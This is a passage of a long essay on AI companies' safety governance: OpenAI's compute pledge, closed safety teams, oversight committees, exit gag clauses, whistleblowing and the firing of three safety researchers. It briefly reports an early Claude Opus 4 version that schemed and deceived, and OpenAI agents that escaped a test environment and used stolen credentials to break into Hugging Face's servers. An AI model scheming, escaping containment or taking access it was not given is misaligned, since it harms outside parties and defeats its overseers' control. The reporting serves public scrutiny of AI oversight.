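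That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to AI safety. OpenAI replied that it still upheld the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company and not just one team. Altman repeated this in a post that NDTV reproduced.

OpenAI had some basis for this answer, because it had said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about controlling superintelligence, and "safety efforts across the entire company" could include more ordinary work, such as stopping a chatbot from giving harmful advice. Under this broader description, OpenAI might meet the 20% target without funding the research it had announced, and it did not publish figures that would let outsiders check.

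Other teams at OpenAI were probably short of chips too, since ChatGPT was growing quickly and needed a lot of computing power. But a guaranteed share is useful mainly when chips are scarce. A researcher negotiating for a guaranteed share would need precise terms and someone outside her management to check the records. The Superalignment team had only a public statement, and its leaders' main recourse was to leave. Leike joined Anthropic the month he left, to lead similar research.

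### Teams that OpenAI closed or moved

After Leike left, OpenAI put another co-founder, John Schulman, in charge of alignment research. Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Fortune (2024) listed him and several members of the former Superalignment team among the safety researchers who had recently left. Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working mainly on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16, though this depended on who counted as a safety researcher.

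In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI-readiness team. In February 2026 it closed the Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who had worked since 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, and the others moved to different teams. OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation. The Preparedness team, which assesses whether new models could cause catastrophes, has continued through several changes of leadership. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024 and recruited a new head from Anthropic in early 2026.

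The closed teams did very different work, so their closures do not necessarily show a steady decline. The Superalignment team ran technical experiments, while Mission Alignment was partly a communications group, and closing it would not necessarily make any model more dangerous. The changes can look like a steady decline, especially when they coincide with resignations. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week of each other, at about the time the Mission Alignment team closed.

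A technical team's research may continue after the team closes. Suppose a company disbands a safety team of 25 people, and 20 of them continue the same experiments in other departments with the same number of chips. The company has lost at most a fifth of its safety staff, and its engineers may take more notice of safety researchers sitting beside them. Another company might keep its safety team intact but take away nine tenths of the team's chips, which would stop most of its experiments without a closure for newspapers to report. Something like this happened to the Superalignment team, whose managers were refusing its requests well before they disbanded it.

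To show that safety work had fallen, an outsider would need to know how many people did it before and after the reorganisations, how much computing power they used and how early they could test new models. Knowing how often their advice changed a release would also help. Companies rarely publish any of this. The reorganisations show that executives could close or move these teams when they chose, and no team member is known to have had a contractual right to prevent it.

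### Google's responsibility team

Google's transfer of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs raises the same difficulty. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) dates the move to early September. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on an internal email.

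Staff told managers that they would see less of what the Gemini teams were building, and some asked to join research groups instead. They also feared for their independence. Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy, so it has a direct interest in persuading governments that Google's models are safe, and it might not welcome a finding that a model could help make a weapon.

Google's *Building for our AI future* gave a good reason for moving other responsible AI teams into DeepMind in 2024: "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The 2026 transfer moved a team in the opposite direction.

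One argument for the new arrangement is that a team that reports to the head of a lab may find it difficult to criticise that lab's most important product. Companies often separate their auditors from the people they audit for this reason. Another is that global affairs deals with the regulators who increasingly ask for safety tests. But a separate department can protect independence only if the team keeps its access to the models and reports to someone who wants to hear bad news.

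Google has previously run a review team, Responsible Innovation, from global affairs. BTW Media reports that the team carried out more than 500 reviews in a year, checking projects against the company's AI principles. Google restructured the team after its founder, Jen Gennai, suddenly left, and said the work would continue in a stronger form. The number of reviews shows that a team in global affairs can examine many projects, but not how many of those projects Google changed or stopped as a result.

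The most useful evidence about the team that moved in 2026 would be whether it still gets new Gemini models as early as before and can still delay a release. The staff's worst fears will have been wrong if both remain true. But if the team starts receiving models only after Google has set a launch date, the new reporting line will have mattered a great deal.

### OpenAI's safety committee

A veto over releases would give a safety body more power than any reporting line, but employees can defeat a formal power by threatening to leave, as they did at OpenAI. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI used its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Many of them also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about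 $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its members. He left that September, when the company turned it into an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee would receive briefings on the safety of major models and could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. At that point, this power came from OpenAI's board, which could presumably have taken it away.

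State officials strengthened the committee's position in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. It needed the attorneys general of California and of Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to oppose the plan. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the two officials obtained (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

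The committee stayed with the non-profit, and Delaware's attorney general said it would have the power to stop the release of a new product (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The non-profit also kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors (Delaware News, 2025). According to a signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

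These terms are much stronger than the 20% pledge. They appear in corporate documents and signed commitments, and a state attorney general can take action if OpenAI breaks them. The company's safety researchers have no such power, but they no longer depend entirely on executives keeping their word.

The terms still leave directors a lot of discretion. A director who believes that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful competitors could argue, without mentioning profit, that a quick release serves the mission. The power to stop a release may also be little help when a company uses a powerful model only internally. The committee can oversee how OpenAI develops its models, but it is less clear whether the committee could make OpenAI stop using a model it had no plans to release.

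Critics also doubt that the people with these powers are independent enough to use them. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, welcomed the committee's authority but pointed out that the non-profit and the company had the same directors, except for Kolter, who sat only on the non-profit's board. The non-profit's power to replace the company's directors means little if its own directors would be replacing themselves. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reports that Delaware required the non-profit to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the committee's chair. That reduces the overlap but still allows most directors to sit on both boards.

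Weissman, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to impose them, but its failure supports his point. Todor Markov, another former employee, found the 2025 outcome better than he had expected.

The committee's record could help settle the argument, but it is confidential. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had taken certain precautions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. If the committee has never used its veto, outsiders cannot tell whether developers are fixing problems in advance or the committee is reluctant to confront the company.

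### Releases that companies delayed or changed

Safety work has sometimes changed what a company released. In September 2023 Anthropic promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to put stronger protections in place before releasing models with certain dangerous abilities. When it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. It released the model that May with filters that blocked dangerous biological and chemical questions and answers, and with tighter security against theft.

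The policy probably influenced the release. It set out the test and the response in advance, and Anthropic applied stronger protections even though the result was uncertain. But about a week earlier, the company had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also wrote the policy, interpreted the results and could change the rules, which made the promise easier to keep. Without the policy, it might still have added the filters to protect its reputation.

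Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it often schemed and deceived, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the problem. The advice may have affected the extra training, but companies rarely release early versions unchanged anyway.

OpenAI provided a clearer example of a delay in July 2025, when Altman postponed a model whose weights anyone could download because the company needed more time for safety tests. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back after release. Researchers trained a version of the model to be as good as possible at biological and cyber tasks, to see what a malicious user could do with it. An internal safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the company's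 threshold for high risk. OpenAI released the model in August.

The delay gave researchers time to run tests relevant to the decision. But it lasted only a few weeks, and the results allowed the release to go ahead, so nobody learned whether OpenAI would have accepted a refusal. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to wait, since the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong competing model at about the same time. The advisory group could make recommendations, but executives made the decision.

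A year earlier, in 2024, OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company had a safety team and a written testing policy in both years, so these alone can't explain why it delayed one model and not the other.

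Companies can also stop work for reasons unrelated to a safety team's powers. In August 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pause does not show that a safety team could have ordered one, because executives have their own reasons to stop after a security incident, even though two weeks without training is expensive for a leading AI company.

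In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate protections in advance. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, but competitors nearly always carry on, so a promise that a company can drop for this reason will rarely stop it from doing anything.

Two months later Anthropic kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their own software first. Some outsiders suspected a shortage of chips was also a reason. Anthropic said its scaling policy had not required the restriction, so its executives could have sold the model to everyone without breaking that promise.

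## Non-disparagement clauses and the threat to vested shares

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in the first half of 2024, and most said little in public about why, probably in part because of their exit agreements. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement that "forbids them, for the rest of their lives, from criticizing their former employer" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised the company, could lose all their vested equity.

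### How the exit papers worked

The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's employee equity required former employees to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. New employees had little reason to worry about this, because a general release is ordinarily just a waiver of legal claims. They learned only when they left that OpenAI's release was a long document that banned criticism of the company and any mention of the agreement itself, sent disputes to private arbitration and limited the recruitment of former colleagues.

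In return, the employee kept units she had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to vested shares "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. The documents also gave OpenAI absolute discretion to reduce the units of anyone it had dismissed to zero and to decide who could take part in tender offers.

Vox reported on one former employee who refused to sign the first agreement OpenAI sent him and sought a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his units and sent new papers, which warned that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He described the tactic as part of a "legal retaliation toolbox".

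Other departing employees had little time to decide. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, although the equity documents allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox as reporting that most people gave in.

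Legal advice might have changed some of these decisions, but a week is not long to find a lawyer. One person who signed wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they were later advised the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. They had never felt threatened. They had assumed that OpenAI could not possibly mean to sue people for saying true and reasonable things, and they had sold all their units to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. The clause therefore does not explain every former employee's silence. Some may have had nothing critical to say, and others may not have noticed what they signed.

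### Kokotajlo's refusal

Quartz reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement and wrote publicly that he had given up his units, which he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. People who had signed weren't allowed to say that the agreement existed, so it took someone who hadn't signed to draw attention to it.

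Quartz reported that Kokotajlo had lost his equity. OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even when people refused to sign. Both accounts could be true if Kokotajlo gave up his units because he expected the company to cancel them. OpenAI withdrew the threat on 23 May, fewer than 60 days after he left, so his deadline to sign had probably not passed. The documents Vox published contain threats to cancel units but no record of a cancellation.

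### What Altman said he knew

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (Pixel Envy reproduces the statement).

On 22 May Vox published documents that made it harder to believe Altman had not known about the threat to vested shares. He had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known.

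Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents, but not that he had read every clause. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, but this one controlled most of what OpenAI's employees expected to earn. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into it without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier, so some people at OpenAI knew about the problem before Vox reported it. They may have been working on a correction, as Kwon said, but former employees heard nothing about one until after the story appeared.

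### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. Quartz quotes a spokesperson saying OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

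OpenAI's non-disparagement clause changed faster than any other term in these case histories. OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised, and Meta and DeepMind kept their tighter publication rules after the press reported them. OpenAI's exit documents differed because they threatened the pay of everyone who worked there. Even engineers with no interest in safety research could learn from Vox that their vested units were less secure than they had thought. Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that some employees were used to ordinary NDAs but objected to tying their shares to a ban on criticism.

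OpenAI also gave up little by backing down. If it had never cancelled any units, it lost no money by promising not to, and it needed to reassure the researchers it was trying to hire. It lost some control over what former employees said about it, but by then the clause was hurting its reputation more than most former employees could have.

The terms became public because former employees took the risk of giving Vox the documents. Any who had signed the agreement were probably breaching it by doing so.

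### What the release left in place

OpenAI did not release people whose clauses were mutual. NDTV reported that the company repeated this exception in a July 2024 letter to senators. OpenAI did not say whom the exception covered, but participants in a LessWrong discussion guessed that it mainly covered the people who had left to found Anthropic. If they were right, OpenAI and the leaders of a major competitor had agreed not to criticise each other. Such a deal is fairer than a threat to someone's shares, but it still keeps the public from hearing criticism from some of the people who know the company best.

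Former employees' access to tender offers also remained uncertain. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. In July a group of senators asked the company to give up any power to keep critics out of these sales. It replied that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, which did not address access to the sales. One critic of this reply thought OpenAI was very unlikely to exclude anyone, because doing so would look terrible after Altman's promise. If so, the company had good reason to say plainly that it would not exclude critics, and by not saying so it left former employees slightly more afraid than they needed to be. Former employees did sell units in the October 2025 tender offer, but it is not clear whether any prominent critics were among them.

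Above all, people remained bound by the confidentiality agreements they had signed on joining. The difference matters for what a former employee can say to a journalist:

| What she tells the journalist | Under the old exit papers | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| That she had to sign an exit agreement | Breach | Allowed |
| That she no longer trusts OpenAI's leaders | Breach | Allowed |
| That a safety test already described in the press was reckless | Breach | Allowed |
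| That an unreleased model failed a safety test | Breach | Still a breach of confidentiality, unless the law protects her |

The company could therefore still dismiss her warning as vague, and she could not respond by producing the test results.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the release, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from DeepMind, one current and one former. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Dropping the exit clause did little to protect them, because they could still lose their jobs.

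Because whistleblower laws did little for people warning about lawful risks, the signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with "any vested economic benefit";
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let them raise such concerns in public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets;
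- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

As worded, the first request would cover exclusion from tender offers as well as cancellation of vested shares, while OpenAI's assurances did not cover both. The last request goes furthest because it would limit confidentiality agreements as well as bans on criticism.

William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told Business Insider (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024) that the exit agreements and the firing of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had led to the four principles. His *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* distinguishes two kinds of information that standard confidentiality agreements protect: trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, and other confidential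 information, such as internal discussions or details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage.

Suppose an employee knows that her company switched off a safety monitor for a month to save computing power. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning this, but the public might want to know. Under the letter's proposal, she would first report it through the anonymous process, if an adequate one existed, and could go public if that failed. She would need a law to protect her if she disclosed it under an ordinary NDA.

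A company could fairly object that the employee would be judging for herself whether the process had failed, and that she might have misunderstood the monitor's purpose or might publish details that help an attacker. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They insisted on the freedom to go public mainly while no adequate process existed, which gives companies a reason to create one.

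OpenAI's changes partly met the first two requests. It had set up an anonymous "Integrity Line" for safety and legal concerns in March 2024, before the letter. But the letter also asked for a route to regulators and outside experts, and for anonymity that employees could verify. In August, Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, asked OpenAI how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it. The answers would show whether the line was useful. As far as is publicly known, no leading AI company has accepted the letter's fourth request.

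### The complaint to the SEC

The May release dealt mainly with public criticism. In July 2024, news broke of a complaint to the SEC about whether OpenAI's agreements also kept employees from talking to the government. The whistleblowers were anonymous, and their lawyer referred only to "one or more" of them in a letter to the SEC, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

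The whistleblowers' law firm listed four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It said the agreements banned criticism without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and required employees to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also said employees had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements were illegal, and give up the financial awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

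The consent requirement was potentially more damaging than the ban on criticism, because an employee who asks her employer for permission to report it to the government identifies herself as a whistleblower before any official has heard her. Senator Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many such requests it had received since 2023 and whether it had allowed the disclosures. A very low number could mean either that employees had nothing to report or that they were afraid to ask.

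The firm wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report. The violations are one side's allegations. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, and it normally keeps investigations confidential unless it brings a case.

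OpenAI told senators on 31 July that it had updated its documents that month and written to employees again. Its handbook now said that employees could report to any government agency. The whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, dated 1 July and made public on the 13th, may have prompted these changes. But OpenAI had been revising its documents since May and was also facing questions from Congress at the time.

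Warren and Trahan spotted a weakness in the new wording and asked which document would prevail if the handbook allowed a report but a signed agreement forbade it. A company can rewrite its handbook at any time, and an employee who has read both documents may reasonably worry more about the agreement she signed.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

OpenAI's troubles led people to ask other AI companies about their exit agreements. In the summer of 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely included non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the clauses since 1 June. Anthropic had never made vested equity depend on the clauses.

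This made Anthropic's clauses much less coercive than OpenAI's. A departing employee who refused to sign lost her severance but kept everything she had already earned. But severance often goes to people the company has asked to leave, and some of them will have had disagreements with its managers that the public would want to hear about.

McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". The LessWrong user habryka replied that the agreements he knew of were perfectly clear and explicitly forbade people to mention the clause. In a follow-up in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish said that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. McCandlish added that everyone could now talk about having signed one, though Anthropic would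 continue to honour its own obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. Permission to say that she had signed did not free a former employee to criticise the company, but it let her warn people not to mistake her silence for approval.

In October 2024 Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose non-disparagement clauses that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it did offer would leave them free to raise such concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. The commitment was close to the first request in the "Right to Warn" letter and, like the letter, covered safety concerns but not other complaints, such as how a manager had treated someone.

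Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes the company's governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP". The notes on policy changes that Anthropic (2026) published up to May do not mention dropping the promise, and they report that the company had expanded the channels through which employees can report breaches of the policy. This suggests that the promise survives, but a summary of changes is weaker evidence than the policy's wording.

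A former employee would be safer with a signed release than with this promise, because Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework and expects to keep changing it. The February rewrite dropped an earlier commitment to stop training if Anthropic could not guarantee adequate protections. The promise also does not mention confidential information, so a researcher could call Anthropic's safety case weak but might not be able to quote the internal document that convinced her.

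### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

A similar clause still bound some of Google DeepMind's London staff more than two years after OpenAI withdrew its own. After Sofia Liguori and another researcher resigned in October 2026, British colleagues checked their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

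The Washington Post broke the story on 3 November. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that the newspaper had seen one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The clause clearly exists, since the Post read it and Google discussed it, but the account of how employees reacted rests on the two anonymous sources. Wilkins reports that they described a discussion group with dozens of participants, some of whom compared the clause to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Two people cannot speak for all of DeepMind, and there are no public figures for how many employees have the clause or how many object to it.

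Google said that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and that contracts for new hires no longer extend it past employment. The A.V. Club quotes a spokesperson as telling the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Some evidence for this is that Neel Nanda signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by name while working at DeepMind, whereas the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

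If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose nothing by sending existing staff a written release, as OpenAI did. It may not have done so because changing many contracts is tedious and it sees no urgency, or because it wants to keep the option of enforcing the clause against someone who does it serious harm. Current employees can't tell which explanation is true, and they may say less in either case.

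Unlike OpenAI's staff, DeepMind's staff hold shares in a listed company, Google's parent Alphabet, so they do not depend on tender offers to sell them. The employees who spoke to the Post still said that the clause discouraged public discussion. If they are right, a stock-market listing will end a company's power over vested shares, but former employees will not feel entirely free to speak because they will still fear a lawsuit from a company like Google.

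### What former staff said once they were free

The most specific early disclosure about OpenAI's conduct appeared twelve days after the release but did not depend on it, because Kokotajlo had never signed the exit agreement. He was already free to criticise the company when he told the New York Times about Microsoft's tests in India. Microsoft first denied his account. It later admitted that it had used an early version of GPT-4 there before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, according to Warren and Trahan. The tests took place in 2022, but the public did not learn about them until more than a year after GPT-4 came out.

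Warren and Trahan noticed the same delay in other cases, where OpenAI's employees seemed to have aired their safety concerns publicly only after a product was on sale. Ending the ban on criticism could not do much about this, because details of an unreleased model are nearly always confidential. An employee who wants to stop a launch has to persuade her managers, go to an official the law allows her to tell, or break her NDA.

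Kokotajlo had called OpenAI's leaders reckless, and readers wanted to know what he had seen. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised a related question in June 2024. Confidentiality is one reason former employees give few details. They may also have few to give, because much of their case concerned what OpenAI might do with more powerful models in the future.

In September 2024, William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His testimony was useful to legislators, who had no other way to learn this. OpenAI has since tightened its security, but it had plenty of other reasons to do so, including the growing value of its models and the risk of foreign espionage.

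OpenAI's exit agreements influenced legislators more than anything former employees disclosed about a particular model. Grassley wrote to OpenAI about the agreements in August 2024 and introduced his AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May. If Congress passes it, the act will also protect people who have never worked at OpenAI.

Former employees may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to keep its non-profit in control of the business. In April 2025 twelve of them, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, asked the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company to consider their brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end that control. OpenAI announced its decision less than a month later.

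OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could have opposed the plan in court, and that power probably mattered much more than a brief from former employees. Still, the brief gave them and the public an account of what OpenAI had told its staff about the non-profit's importance. Anyone who had signed the old exit papers would have risked their shares by joining the brief.

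## Dismissals of safety staff

OpenAI's changes to its exit papers helped people who had already left, but current employees could still lose their jobs at any time. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three replied a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They said they had followed the company's working norms in place at the time.

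All three had worked on monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model is monitorable if people or other programs can spot bad behaviour by reading that reasoning. Korbak had also co-written OpenAI's safety strategy. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees later used.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Much of the dispute goes back to July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

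OpenAI invited METR to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

Greenblatt later became central to the case against the three. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). People who care about privacy often use this setting, but once the messages are gone, the company can't check them and the employees can't prove they were harmless.

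Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. The article also mentions another security concern at the time, the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

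### The two accounts

OpenAI explained the firings publicly only in general terms. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it never fires anyone for that. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

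OpenAI did not list the violations, so most of the specific allegations are public only because the researchers answered them. They may have left out a charge that was harder to answer. OpenAI hinted at this when it said its investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed.

**Contacts with METR.** Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, in person, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Korbak answered that "talking to METR was my job". According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was writing its internal policies while conducting it. OpenAI did not connect the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini, so the two sides disagree about what the accusation was.

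Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that people cannot monitor. He says that he discussed this with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. If so, there should be emails that confirm it. Even if he did everything he describes, the work still risked revealing sensitive information. Companies can hardly agree to avoid a type of model without describing it, and a description that means little to one engineer may tell a competitor's engineer a good deal.

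Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept arriving in her inbox alongside her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. This should be the easiest of the disputed facts to check, because OpenAI would have records of her requests and of which messages she opened. If the records support her, the email alone was a very weak reason to fire someone.

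On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concern that it made the model harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say they don't know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. OpenAI's public statements did not accuse them of this leak, so the three may have been responding to rumours among the staff. Another rumour concerned a memo meant for the board. The researchers say nobody at OpenAI asked them about it.

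### What a written rule would have settled

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers describe norms that were partly unwritten and still changing. Both could be accurate, because a company may have a clear written policy against sharing sensitive information and also a custom of letting safety staff talk fairly freely to outsiders it trusts. An employee who follows the custom breaks the policy, and managers can decide later whether to enforce it.

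Such an arrangement is riskier for safety researchers than for most of their colleagues. Their work involves so much contact with outside experts that they will break a vague rule more often, even if no manager wants to silence them.

Suppose OpenAI had given Korbak a one-page authorisation when the investigation began, and Balesni had a similar page for his talks with other companies. Korbak's page would have named the three investigators and let him discuss anything the agents did between 7 and 13 July. He would have needed a particular executive's approval to discuss the model's design, and he would have had to use a company account that stored his messages.

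| Dispute | What the authorisation would have settled | What could still be in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and METR | Whom he could talk to, about what, and on which app | Whether a particular message gave away part of the design |
| Balesni and other companies | Which documents he could share | Whether the executive who approved a document understood how much it revealed |
| Wang and the email | Nothing | Whether she opened the message by accident |
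| The leak to The Information | Nothing, because any rule would forbid it | Who was responsible |

The authorisation would therefore have helped two of the three. It would also have helped OpenAI, which could have cited the limit an employee had exceeded without revealing what the employee had said.

Written rules have drawbacks, though. Company lawyers would probably make them stricter than the customs they replaced. The letter asks OpenAI both to preserve "high-trust, high-bandwidth" work with outsiders and to set out clear procedures for it, and these requests partly conflict. In an investigation with no precedent, somebody will always need to discuss a subject that the rule doesn't mention. Naming a person who must decide the same day whether the discussion is allowed would reduce the problem, but that person might often refuse.

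The authorisation would not have protected anyone's job either, since an at-will employer doesn't need to show that an employee broke a rule. A sought-after researcher could ask for stronger terms when she joins, such as written reasons for any dismissal and a chance to answer them first. The company could still suspend her access to its systems while it waited for her reply, so its secrets would be no less safe. With such a term, Korbak would have had the charge against him in writing, and all three could have responded to the story about the memo.

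### The three requests

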